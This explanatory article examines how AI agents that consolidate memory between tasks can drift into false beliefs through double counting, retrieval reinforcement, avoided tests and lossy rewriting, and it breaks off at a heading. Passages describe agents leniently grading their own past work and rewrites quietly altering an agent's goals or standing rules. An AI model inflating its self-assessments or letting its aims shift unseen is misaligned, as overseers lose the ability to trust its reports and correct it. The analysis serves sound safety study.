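# How AI agents that reflect between tasks can drift, and how changes to their memory can be kept in check

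## What is an idle reflection loop?

An idle reflection loop is a process that an AI agent runs when no user has given it work. The agent rereads records of its past, draws conclusions from them and writes those conclusions into the memory that guides its later work. Developers build these loops because an agent's memory otherwise fills up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the open-source project OpenClaw all offer a version called *dreaming*.

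The agent writes the text that it will later treat as knowledge, so a mistake in that text can become a premise in its later reasoning. The loop can repeat the mistake many times before a person checks it.

### Sessions, forgetting and memory

An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and acts over many steps. One continuous run of an agent is a *session*. During a session, the model works from its weights and its *context*. The weights are the numerical parameters that hold whatever it learned in training. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (words or fragments of words) that a model receives when it generates text.

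The context has a maximum size, called the context window, and each session starts with a new context. Ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights, so an agent loses whatever it worked out in one session unless it wrote the result down. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, compare this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. The model has what it learned in training and what is in its current context, but no memory of anything in between.

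In *Agent memory*, Rijo (2026) defines agent memory as storage that lets an agent keep facts, preferences and past actions across separate sessions. The *memory store* is the set of files or records outside the model that holds this material. In *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI*, Dobson (2026) points out that the application places selected summaries of earlier interactions next to the current prompt and the model itself does not change, so this is not memory in the psychological sense. A stored belief affects the agent only as text that the model reads, so people can also read, edit or delete it.

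Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) divides an agent's memory into four layers, according to a Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026).

- *Raw episodes* are the unedited records of what an agent saw, did and achieved on one task. Developers also call them transcripts or trajectories. They are long, and most of their content has no bearing on the next task.
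- *Notes* are the items that the agent selects, often while it works. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Anthropic post, explains the difficulty: while events are still unfolding the agent cannot know which of them will matter, so each note amounts to a prediction.
- *Linked pages* work like a small wiki. They gather material by topic and connect related entries.
- *Preloaded text* goes into the context at the start of every session, whether or not the agent looks for it.

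Cloudflare gives developers an example of text that is always in the context. A block headed "MEMORY" holds three facts, including that the user prefers dark mode, and is shown using 495 of its 1,100 available tokens. Larger material, such as logs or accumulated notes, stays outside the context until the agent searches it. The text that is always loaded has to stay small because its token allowance is limited and because, as 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, too much preloaded text weakens a model's adherence to its instructions. These limits create steady pressure to turn long records into short statements.

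Those short statements are mostly *lessons*, which are rules, summaries or skills that the model infers from raw episodes and stores. Some designs also have a *belief store*, the part of memory that holds claims the agent treats as true, sometimes with a confidence value for each.

Two operations produce and maintain this material. In *reflection*, the model reads records of its own past and writes conclusions about them. In *consolidation*, it merges, rewrites or deletes stored memories to make the store shorter or better ordered. Dreaming is the product name for consolidation that runs in the background between sessions, and it usually includes some reflection. 杨 lists several jobs for Anthropic's version, including correcting faulty notes, building linked pages and choosing what to preload. Either operation becomes an idle reflection loop when it runs repeatedly without a user's task and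 its output feeds later runs.

Two similar techniques are easy to confuse with an idle reflection loop. One is *compaction*, which replaces the older turns of a long conversation with a summary so that the work can continue. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that compaction stays within a single conversation with a single agent, whereas dreaming draws on past sessions and memory stores from many agents. The other is changing the model's weights. Google Research's *The sleep framework* describes a "sleep" phase that trains recent knowledge into the model's parameters, which leaves no list of lessons for a person to read or delete.

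### One full cycle

Suppose an agent sends files to a client's server on behalf of a small firm.

1. The agent works. It has to upload a 40-megabyte report, and the first attempt times out because the server happens to be restarting. The agent splits the file into four parts, and all four go through.
2. It records. The software around the model saves the whole transcript, and the agent adds a note: "40 MB upload timed out; four 10 MB parts worked." The note is accurate.
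3. It goes idle. The session closes and its context disappears.
4. It rereads. At night a timer starts a new run of the model. There is no user and no task, only a standing instruction to review recent transcripts and notes.
5. It infers a lesson: "This server rejects files above 10 MB. Always split them." The transcript fits this explanation. It fits a brief outage equally well.
6. It rewrites the store. The rule replaces the note and moves into the preloaded text.
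7. The next session starts from the new store. The agent has a 25-megabyte file to send, splits it into three parts straight away, and all three arrive.

In step 7, the agent's output becomes its input, because the model reads its own inference as background knowledge. The same thing happens again, less visibly, the following night. The newest transcript records a successful split upload, and the model can read this as support for the rule, even though a whole file would also have gone through and nobody has tried to send one since the outage.

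We can write the cycle in two lines. Let M(n) be the memory store at the start of cycle n, E(n) the raw episodes from that cycle, and W(n) the input from outside the agent, such as tasks, tool results and corrections.

E(n) = act(M(n), W(n))

M(n+1) = reflect(M(n), E(n))

The old store appears in both lines. It influences the new store directly, because the model rereads it, and indirectly, because it shaped the actions that the episodes record. Outside information enters only through W(n). An *outside check* is a signal in W(n) that the agent did not produce and that bears on whether a lesson is right, such as a test result, a correct answer, or a person's correction. When the agent has little or no work, W(n) is close to empty, and the new store depends almost entirely on the old one.

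After step 6 in the example, the store holds the rule but not the timeout that prompted it, unless it also keeps *provenance*, a record of where each item came from and what material it was based on.

### Where the design came from

Most parts of the idle reflection loop came from three research systems. The two oldest are Generative Agents and Reflexion. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on evaluating agent memory, describes both as foundational and credits Generative Agents with the principle that an agent manages its own memory.

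*Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated village, Smallville, whose inhabitants were characters run by a language model. Each character had a memory stream, a time-stamped list of everything it perceived, in plain sentences. The stream soon outgrew the context window, so the software had to select from it, and it did so by scoring every memory:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

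Recency decays exponentially, by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the character last retrieved the memory, which halves it in about 138 hours. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory first enters the stream; cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation, using the cosine similarity between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). The software rescaled all three scores to run from 0 to 1 and weighted them equally. Because each retrieval resets recency, a memory that comes up once is a little more likely to come up again, even if nothing in the village has confirmed it.

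The software started a reflection whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day. It gave the model the 100 latest records and asked for the three most salient questions that could be answered from them. It then retrieved memories relevant to each question and asked the model for insights, each with the numbers of the records that supported it. One insight was that Klaus Mueller, a character who had been reading and writing about gentrification, was dedicated to his research. The software added this insight to the stream with pointers to its evidence.

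Reflections were meant to help agents generalise. When an interviewer asked Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, a version of him with only observations picked Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour he passed most often. A version that also had reflections picked Maria, a fellow researcher. Reflections could be retrieved like any other memory, so later ones could build on earlier ones. The researchers intended this and describe trees of increasingly abstract thoughts, with observations only at the leaves. The design therefore already feeds the output of reflection back in as input, and the pointers from each reflection to its source memories are an early form of provenance.

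A second line of work based reflection on whether the agent succeeded or failed. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the agent into three roles. An actor attempts a task and produces a trajectory, and an evaluator scores it. A self-reflection model then reads the trajectory, the score and the existing memory, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead, which the actor receives on its next attempt. The cycle repeats until the evaluator accepts the result. The memory usually holds only one to three of these accounts, and the model's weights don't change. On AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, an agent with Reflexion added completed 130 of 134 tasks.

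How much we can learn about idle reflection from that success depends on where the score comes from, and Shinn and colleagues used several sources. For one set of questions, they compared the agent's answer with the correct one, which is an outside check. For programming, the agent could write its own unit tests; for some household tasks, a language model judged whether the attempt had failed. In the last two cases, much of the judgement comes from a model as well, and Shinn and colleagues list dependence on the model's ability to evaluate itself as a disadvantage of the method. Reflexion also worked between attempts at the same task, so the agent would at least test a wrong lesson on that task within minutes.

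Idle time entered with Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, from the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley. They started from the observation that a model often has the background material, c, long before it has the user's question, q. Normally it does all its reasoning once both are present, with a large computing budget B:

T_B(q, c) → a

where a is the answer. Sleep-time compute moves part of this work forward. While idle, the model turns the context into a new one, c′, that contains inferences likely to be useful. When the question arrives, it answers from c′ with a much smaller budget b:

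S(c) → c′, then T_b(q, c′) → a

Lin and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems they had split into background and a question. It reached the same accuracy with roughly a fifth of the computation after the question was asked. The benefit was largest when the question was easy to predict from the background.

In the sleep-time prompt, which is in the appendix, Lin and colleagues instruct the model to reorganise and consolidate its memories, give new information priority over old, and draw all the logical conclusions and potential hypotheses it can. If the model is uncertain, it should consider the possibilities privately and then "state the most likely new facts that would replace the old facts". The memory therefore records a plain statement without the model's doubt. Whether the model later checks this statement depends on the answering prompt. In the briefest version, Lin and colleagues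 tell it not to recompute anything already in the memory block, while in the most thorough they tell it to check the contents and recalculate every number before use.

A confident guess does limited damage in a mathematics problem that soon ends. Lin and colleagues assumed just one idle phase and one active phase, and left repeated rounds to future work. An idle loop forms when c′, the context rewritten during the idle phase, becomes the starting context c of the next round.

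### What runs in 2026

Commercial and open-source products now implement that loop. The table lists the trigger, input and output of three of them, as described in Anthropic's *Dreams*, OpenAI's *Dreaming* and OpenClaw's *Dreaming*.

| Product | Trigger | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dreaming in Claude Managed Agents | A job that a developer starts through the programming interface | One memory store and 1 to 100 past session transcripts | A new, separate memory store for use in later sessions |
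| ChatGPT's background memory | An automatic background process; no request from the user | The user's chat history | A synthesised memory state for new chats, with a summary page the user can read |
| OpenClaw's nightly sweep | A timer, by default at 3 a.m. | Recent recall records, daily notes and transcripts of interactive sessions | Entries in a long-term memory file, MEMORY.md, and a diary, DREAMS.md |

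Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's hosted service for running agents on its Claude models. It added dreaming in May 2026, and the feature is still a research preview. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), memory captures what each agent learns as it works, and dreaming refines this between sessions and pools it across agents. A dream takes from minutes to a few hours. It merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value and adds new insights. It saves the result as a new store and leaves the original untouched, so a developer can discard the new one. The process becomes a loop when later sessions use the new store, and the feedback is stronger if the next dream takes that store as its input. Because dreaming pools memory, what it concludes from one agent's experience can guide agents that never had that experience.

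ChatGPT is a consumer assistant, and its memory is mostly about the user. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced saved memories, which ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, typically on an explicit cue. A first version of dreaming followed in April 2025. The current version, which the technology news site Thurrott identifies as "Dreaming V3", began to reach paying users in the United States in June 2026. In OpenAI's example, the entry "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the date has passed. This helps keep ChatGPT from recommending restaurants in a city the user has left. But the change is inferred from the calendar, so if the user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it, the revised entry would be false.

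OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves, comes closest to the pure form, because its sweep is on by default and repeats every night. The sweep has three phases named after stages of sleep. "Light" sorts and deduplicates recent material, "REM" writes summaries of recurring themes, and "deep" decides what enters the long-term file. In the deep phase, each candidate gets a weighted score: 0.30 for relevance, 0.24 for the number of short-term signals it has gathered, 0.15 each for recency and for the variety of searches that brought it up, 0.10 for recurrence over several days, and 0.06 for conceptual richness. Appearances in the light and REM phases add a small bonus. Much of the score reflects how often the agent has already dealt with an item, which is a sensible guide to usefulness but provides little evidence that the item is true. To prevent the most direct form of feedback,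 the software strips recalled memories out of transcripts before the sweep, so that the agent cannot relearn them as new information. OpenClaw's developers name sleep-time compute and Generative Agents as influences.

### How the loop can fail

- Self-reinforcement: a belief or behaviour grows stronger through its own earlier effects, without new evidence.
- Runaway growth: the *loop gain*, the share of a change in a belief that returns as further change in the next cycle, reaches one or more.
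- Loss through rewriting: repeated merging and shortening removes the details and conditions that made a lesson correct.
- Error reproduction: a false lesson shapes the agent's actions, and the record of those actions yields the same false lesson again.
- Empty input: an agent without work reflects on its own idle activity and treats the result as experience.
- Changed goals: a rewrite meant for facts alters the agent's aims or standing rules.
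- Drift: beliefs, behaviour or goals change gradually, though no one chose the change and no evidence supports it.
- Lost origins: nobody can tell which entries came from a bad one, so deleting it leaves its descendants in place.

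## How can a stored belief grow stronger without new evidence?

A stored belief such as the 10-megabyte upload rule can grow stronger without new evidence in at least four ways. The agent may count old evidence again, favour memories it has retrieved before, avoid the one action that would prove the belief wrong, or reflect when nothing new has come in. Each has a simple mathematical model, and depending on the model, the belief settles, rises to certainty or stops changing.

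### Counting one observation several times

Bayes' rule sets how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a timeout is three times as likely on a server with a size limit as on one without. An agent whose belief that the server has a limit starts at 0.5 (odds of 1) should move to 0.75 (odds of 3) after seeing a timeout, and stay there until it observes something else.

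If the agent rereads its note on four later nights and treats it as a new timeout each time, it will have multiplied the odds by 3 five times, including once for the original timeout. The odds are then 243 to 1, and the belief is 0.996.

Counting at full strength every time is an extreme case. A model might partly recognise old material, so that each rereading adds only a fraction g of the change before it. This fraction is the loop gain. In logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum:

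ln 3 + g·ln 3 + g²·ln 3 + … = ln 3 / (1 − g), if g is below 1

| Loop gain g | Where a belief of 0.5 ends up after one observation with ratio 3 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.75, the correct value |
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.996, the same as counting the observation five times |
| 1 | No limit; the log-odds rise by ln 3 every cycle |
| Above 1 | No limit; each rise is larger than the last |

A gain below 1 keeps the total finite, but at 0.8 that is little comfort.

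The formula assumes that g is the same for all evidence. If g is 0.5 for contrary evidence as well, one observation with a ratio of 1/3 eventually counts as 1/9 and brings the belief back to 0.5. A uniformly high gain therefore makes an agent overreact in both directions. A false belief persists only if the agent amplifies supporting evidence more than contrary evidence. That could easily happen if the lesson is in preloaded text, which the model rereads every session, while the contrary observation is in a transcript that it opens once. The odds then end at 9 × 1/3 = 3, and the belief stays at 0.75 even though the evidence is evenly balanced.

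Most notes in a memory store are not exact copies of each other. Two summaries of one transcript share some errors and differ in others. For errors that follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give the standard result that k reports are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. At ρ = 1 any number of reports is worth one. At ρ = 0.5, forty notes are worth 1.95 independent observations, and no number of notes is ever worth more than two. An agent that counts forty has gone badly wrong, but so has one that counts a single note.

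### Favouring memories the agent has retrieved before

A Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each turn, a person draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The colours can stand for two equally relevant memories, and the number of balls of each colour can stand for how often an agent has retrieved that memory. Whichever memory the agent retrieves first then has a 2/3 chance of coming up next time.

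After many draws, the red share settles at a value determined by chance. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The early draws affect the final share most, since adding one ball to a hundred hardly changes it.

Stronger reinforcement gives a different outcome. Let the chance of retrieval grow with the square of past retrievals. After one draw the leading memory is ahead by 4 to 1, then by 9 to 1, and the chance that whichever memory came first wins every later draw forever is

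4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × … ≈ 0.54

In the remaining 46% of cases, both memories are drawn at least once, but from some point on only one of them is drawn. Weaker-than-proportional reinforcement, such as a square root, pulls their shares of the draws back towards equality.

Real systems differ in how much retrieval strengthens a memory. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes MemoryBank, a chatbot memory that strengthens important and frequently accessed entries and lets neglected ones fade. OpenClaw's promotion score also rewards earlier recalls. The recency bonus in Generative Agents has a milder effect than the urn model, because it depends on when a memory was last retrieved, not how many times. The urn model also leaves out the query. A lesson about file uploads will not displace a lesson about calendar invitations, so the model fits best when several memories could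 answer the same kind of question.

Retrieving a memory often is different from believing it. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) connects the two in a study of agents that grade their own past episodes, store the grade as a score and reuse the episodes as precedents. It defines a memory's influence as the chance that the agent retrieves it multiplied by the trust the agent then places in it. Correct episodes have a score of 1. Wrong episodes should have a score of 0, but the agent's lenient grading gives them a score of b.

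Suppose the chance of retrieving an episode is proportional to e^(score/T), where a smaller T favours high scores more strongly. If lenient grading gives wrong episodes a score of b instead of 0, it multiplies their influence by at most e^(b/T). With 10 wrong episodes, 90 correct ones that score 1, b = 0.8 and T = 0.5, the chance that a retrieved episode is wrong rises from 1.5% to 6.9%, a factor of 4.7. Choosing memories by similarity alone removes this effect. But if the agent also sees the scores and trusts high-scoring episodes more, the influence of wrong episodes still rises, by a factor equal to its trust in a score of b divided by its trust in a score of 0.

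The theorem compares a memory store with inflated scores to one without them at a single moment, so it gives the size of one step but not the growth over many cycles. The practical effect in the test was also mixed. On BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns questions into database queries, an agent with self-graded memory got 54.0% right, compared with 52.4% for an agent without memory. Lowering the inflated scores, without using correct answers, raised the result to 56.9%.

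### Avoiding the test

A belief can also survive because the agent stops collecting the evidence that would change it. Suppose a tool works 70% of the time, and an agent abandons any tool that fails on its first two calls. The chance of this is 0.3² = 0.09. With 20 such tools, the chance that the agent wrongly abandons at least one is

1 − 0.91²⁰ ≈ 0.85

and on average it loses 1.8 of them. The agent has reasoned quite well at every point. Someone who starts with no idea of the success rate, and treats all rates as equally likely, should estimate 25% after two failures. Trying another tool is a sensible response to that estimate.

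A rule that triggers on any two failures in a row is much worse. A tool with a 30% failure rate will fail twice in a row after about 14 calls on average, so an agent that runs for long enough will abandon all 20 tools.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, nor on a cold one. Denrell and March were writing about people and organisations, and argued that what looks like risk aversion or unwillingness to change can come from ordinary learning, because a learner repeats what worked and gathers no more information about what didn't.

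An agent that overrates a tool keeps using it and discovers the mistake, but an agent that underrates a tool tends to avoid it and so doesn't. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell shows that this bias remains even if the learner uses the unpromising option less often instead of giving it up. Suppose two tools both work 70% of the time, and the agent has called each one twice. Tool A failed both times and tool B succeeded both times. The agent then calls A once more and B ten more times. On average, its estimate for B falls from 100% to 75%, which is nearly right, while its estimate for A rises from 0% to only 23%.

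In Du's example, a reflective agent concludes that "API X always returns errors with parameter Y", avoids that call from then on, and so never sees anything to contradict the conclusion. (An API is an interface through which one program calls another.) Du suggests making the agent cite specific episodes for every reflection, but rightly warns that those episodes may be unrepresentative. The two failures in the tool example really happened, so citing them accurately would leave the false belief in place.

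This model assumes that the agent alone decides what to try. In practice, a user may insist on the tool, a task may leave no alternative, or the stored lesson may expire. An agent that retries an abandoned tool even once a month will usually correct its mistake eventually. Reflecting between tasks does not help, because rereading memory does not call the tool again.

### Reflecting with nothing new to read

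In the remaining mechanism, the model fills the gaps in each ambiguous record with what it already treats as plausible, and the next run reads the result. This can strengthen a belief even without bad luck or miscounting.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out how such a chain develops as part of studying how languages change between generations. In their model, a learner sees some data, chooses a hypothesis about where the data came from, and produces new data for the next learner, who sees nothing else. All the learners have the same *prior*, the probabilities they assign to hypotheses before seeing any data. For an agent, the hypothesis is a lesson, the data are its notes, and the prior is whatever the model's weights and standing instructions incline it to believe.

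The failed upload has two possible explanations, a size limit and a brief outage, and the outage is the true one. The model's prior gives the size limit a probability of 0.7, perhaps because many servers have one. Every night the agent writes one note, which has a 0.9 probability of pointing to the explanation the agent currently holds and a 0.1 probability of pointing to the other. The next night, a new run sees only that note.

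By Bayes' rule, a note pointing to the limit gives the limit a probability of 0.95, and a note pointing to the outage gives it 0.21. Suppose the model picks an explanation at random with these probabilities. It then switches from outage to limit with probability 0.28 on any night, and from limit to outage with probability 0.12. Griffiths and Kalish show that in the long run the share of time spent on the limit depends only on these two rates:

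0.28 / (0.28 + 0.12) = 0.70

This is exactly the prior. An agent that starts with the true explanation has a 0.72 probability of still holding it after one night, 0.35 after five nights, and 0.30 after ten. The original evidence loses about 40% of its remaining influence each night.

The result does not depend on the numbers. If a hypothesis is drawn from the prior, data are generated from it, and a new hypothesis is drawn from the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for those data, the new hypothesis has the same distribution as the old one. Repeating these steps produces a chain of hypotheses, and once the chain's distribution matches the prior, it stays there. It can reach the prior only if every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other. Griffiths and Kalish call a hypothesis that the chain can enter but never leave a *sink*, and a chain with several sinks gets stuck in one of them.

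Learners that always choose the most probable hypothesis behave differently. In the upload example, where the prior for the size limit is 0.7, such a learner follows whichever explanation the note points to. Because the errors are symmetrical, the agent spends half its time on each. If the prior is 0.95 instead, the learner chooses the size limit even when the note points to the outage. Once the agent adopts that explanation it never leaves it, so a 95% prior becomes permanent certainty. An idle loop may well be closer to this case than to random sampling. *Sleep-time Compute*, for example, prompts the model to record the most likely new fact.

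The convergence result assumes that no outside information ever arrives. If the model reads a note generated by the true cause instead of by its own last belief on one night in five, the true explanation's long-run share rises from 30% to 46%. Griffiths and Kalish's learners also see only the latest data, but many agents keep their raw episodes and can go back to them.

Keeping the old data also matters in *model collapse*, the decline of models trained on the output of earlier models. Rare cases tend to disappear first. A small example shows why it matters whether each generation replaces its data or adds to it. Suppose a model estimates an average from n real measurements, then generates n artificial ones to train the next model.

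- If each generation sees only the latest artificial data, it adds a new random error of the same size, and after 100 generations the variance of the estimate is 100 times what it was after the first.
- If each generation learns from the real measurements and all the artificial ones so far, the error added at generation t is divided by t. The total variance is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65 times the original.

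A memory store that deletes its transcripts after summarising them is like the first case, and a store that keeps and rereads them is like the second. Keeping all the data stops the estimate from drifting away, but it makes double counting worse. After 100 generations the learner has 100 times as much data. If it treats all of that data as independent, its estimated error will be a tenth of the starting error, but its actual error will be 1.3 times the starting error.

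The comparison with model collapse is also limited because collapse damages the model itself, whereas an agent started without its memory store still has an undamaged model.

### Do language models update like this?

A rational reasoner should not be able to predict the direction of its own next change of mind. If it expects tomorrow's reflection to make it more confident, it should be more confident today. In probability theory a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value is a *martingale*. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test. They measured a model's belief b before and after a step of reasoning, on many questions, and fitted a straight line:

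change in b = β₁ · b + β₀ + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive slope means that, whatever the question, high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall compared with the average. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model read the reasoning and rated the belief at each step. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper acceptance and 0.103 for contested opinions. At 0.103, a belief that starts at 0.8 moves up about 0.06 more in one step than one that starts at 0.2.

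Prompting the models to doubt their first opinion barely helped, lowering the average score only from 0.075 to 0.072. Debate between two copies of a model worked better in forecasting, where 12 of 18 scores were negative and none was clearly different from zero. In the other two subjects, almost all the debate scores were positive. Entrenchment was also associated with worse forecasts. At a score of about 0.04, the typical forecast was less accurate than answering 50% every time. He and colleagues did not establish the same link for the paper decisions.

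This is decent evidence that reasoning can strengthen a model's existing beliefs, but weaker evidence about idle loops. The experiments cover reasoning within one run, without stored memory or new outside evidence, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The score also can't show whether entrenchment runs away, because it can be positive even when beliefs settle. For example, beliefs settle in the double-counting model with a gain of 0.5. Yet across many claims with evidence of different strength, the slope (in log-odds) is 0.5 for the first rereading, 0.17 for the second and 0.07 for the third. Telling a settling loop from a runaway one would require following the same beliefs over many cycles to see whether the changes shrink.

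Some failures would pass the test. In a proportional Pólya urn, the expected share after the next draw equals the current share, so the share is a martingale and would pass even though its final value is arbitrary. An agent that has given up on a tool would also pass, because it makes no further updates and so scores zero.

Experiments on repeated evidence test double counting more directly, and their results don't support a single value of g. Shao and colleagues gave four current models puzzles with a hidden yes-or-no state and two sources that each issued three reports. Every report was 65% reliable, and the prompt stated how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other. Three agreeing reports from a source were equivalent to 3.00 independent reports with no dependence, 1.70 and 1.27 at intermediate levels, and 1.00 when they were copies.

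Shao and colleagues then tried to fix this by telling the models to count only the first report from each source. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 puzzles, and their answers moved further from the correct probabilities because they were ignoring good evidence. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate, by about the same amount, when they were copies. The right correction therefore depends on how related the reports are. These models had that information in the prompt, but an agent rereading its own notes usually has to guess.

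The direction of the error also varies between models. In *GraphEcho* (2026), a study of agents that gather evidence from a network of linked claims, Qwen3-4B responded more to extra paths from the same origin than to additional origins. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini became less confident when the extra paths were redundant and more confident when the origins were distinct. Despite this seemingly sound response, Qwen3-8B counted four origins too many when five paths led back to one. When the evidence conflicted, redundant paths raised the probabilities that Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini stated without changing how often they endorsed the claim.

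*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which models strongly discounted exact repetitions. Duplicate notes are therefore less of a concern than notes rewritten by an idle loop, which the model may not treat as repetitions of the old observation. The experiments also found that a model is more likely to adopt an outside error when the error matches an answer it already considers plausible. The model's own earlier notes will often match in this way.

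All the formulas above treat a belief as a number, but most stored beliefs are sentences. Kwon (2026) found in *Manufactured Confidence* that agents discounted hedged memories and followed unhedged ones, whatever source the memory named. Removing "probably" from a memory during consolidation could therefore strengthen a belief in one step.

### A confidence rule worked by hand

A few memory systems do keep a number. Hindsight, from the company Vectorize, is the clearest example. Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, divide its memory into facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, neutral summaries and *opinions*. Each opinion has a confidence c between 0 and 1. When a new fact arrives, the software finds opinions that mention the same people or things, or that have a similar meaning. A language model then labels the fact's relation to each opinion, and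 the label determines the new confidence:

- reinforce: c + α, up to a maximum of 1
- weaken: c − α, down to a minimum of 0
- contradict: c − 2α, down to a minimum of 0
- neutral: no change

In the paper's example, the opinion that Python is the best general-purpose language for data science starts at 0.70, rises to 0.85 after a supporting fact, and falls to 0.55 after facts about rival languages. These figures fit α = 0.15.

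In the upload example, the opinion "this server rejects files above 10 MB" starts with a confidence of 0.70. The agent splits a file, the parts arrive, and the software stores this as one of the agent's experiences. If the model labels it "reinforce", confidence rises to 0.85, and a second split upload labeled the same way raises it to 1.00. Neither upload tested the claim, but each added a full step, so the loop behaves as if the gain were 1 until confidence reaches the ceiling.

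Then someone sends a 40-megabyte file in one piece and it arrives. This refutes the opinion, and the rule lowers its confidence to 0.70, where it began. (The model may also reword the opinion after a contradiction, which could repair the damage.)

Hindsight's rule changes confidence by the same amount for strong and weak evidence. A contradiction counts twice as much as a supporting fact, so over time confidence tends to fall whenever contradictions make up more than a third of the relevant facts. If 60% of facts support a claim and 40% contradict it, all equally strongly, Bayes' rule would make the agent more confident, while Hindsight's rule would push confidence towards zero. With a split of 70% and 30%, Hindsight's rule would raise confidence too. Its confidence score therefore depends more on which side of the one-third threshold the evidence falls than on how probable the claim is.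 One advantage of the rule is that confidence can always come back down, whereas a Bayesian agent that reaches a probability of exactly 1 can't be moved by any evidence.

The rest of the design strengthens the feedback. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, Hindsight's reflection step reads opinions and summaries before raw facts, then writes new beliefs back. Hindsight also has settings for scepticism, literalism and empathy. Latimer and colleagues illustrate them with two agents that have the same facts about remote work. One concludes that remote work is a net positive, the other that it threatens consistent performance. The settings act as a prior, much like the one in Griffiths and Kalish's chains. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) adds the criticism that a single confidence number doesn't preserve the evidence behind it, so when the number drops nobody can reconstruct why.

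Hindsight answered up to 91.4% of questions correctly on LongMemEval, a test of memory over many conversations. This result doesn't show whether the rule works, because Latimer and colleagues chose neutral settings for these runs to keep the system from forming strong opinions.

Vectorize's current documentation describes a different measure, the *proof count*, which is the number of stored facts that support a consolidated belief in its *Observations*. Each belief also comes with quotations from those facts. The quotations partly address the criticism about lost evidence, but the count can still rise with little or no new evidence for the belief. In the documentation's example, the belief that Redis (a database) is excellent for caching goes from two supporting facts to three when the agent learns that Redis has great community support, which has little to do with caching. The software also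 combines the evidence for two near-identical beliefs when it merges them, so it can count one event twice if each belief is supported by a separate record of that event.

According to Vectorize's *resolving memory conflicts* (2026), the model that decides how a new fact affects existing beliefs is given their proof counts. It may be less likely to overturn a belief with a high count, yet a high count can be easy to produce. One Vectorize post describes a group of thirty agents that writes the same fact to a shared memory thirty times.

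## Why can memory get worse each time it is rewritten?

An idle loop may rewrite the same lesson dozens of times. Suppose each rewrite keeps a given detail with probability r, and the model can't look up the original. The detail then survives n rewrites with probability

rⁿ

At r = 0.95, this is 60% after 10 rewrites and 8% after 50. Some details matter more than others. For example, if the upload note loses the fact that it describes a single upload, it reads as a general rule. An entry that the agent writes once and never edits has r = 1, but a store of such entries keeps growing.

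*AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss within single web tasks. One agent rewrote its whole memory at every step, while another could only add to its memory. When the website rejected an action by the rewriting agent, the error message was always in memory one step later, but only 25.6% of the time after two steps and 0.8% after five. Some of this forgetting is harmless, because an agent that has recovered from an error no longer needs the message. Still, the rewriting agent repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, and the other agent 1.29 times. Both agents had trained weights, and better training examples closed about two thirds of the gap in task success, so a model can learn to rewrite more carefully.

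Rewriting can also change a detail without removing it. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, followed memories through repeated consolidation and checked whether each still gave the right time and status (planned, uncertain or completed) for an event. With a Qwen model, the share with altered timing rose from 7.0% when first written to 91.1% by the fourth round, and the share with altered status rose from 12.0% to 92.6%. With a Gemma model, the final figures were 69.7% for timing and 78.1% for status. Liu and Zhao call these trends descriptive, not causal, because the records and the writing settings also differed between rounds.

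### Does the rewritten memory still help?

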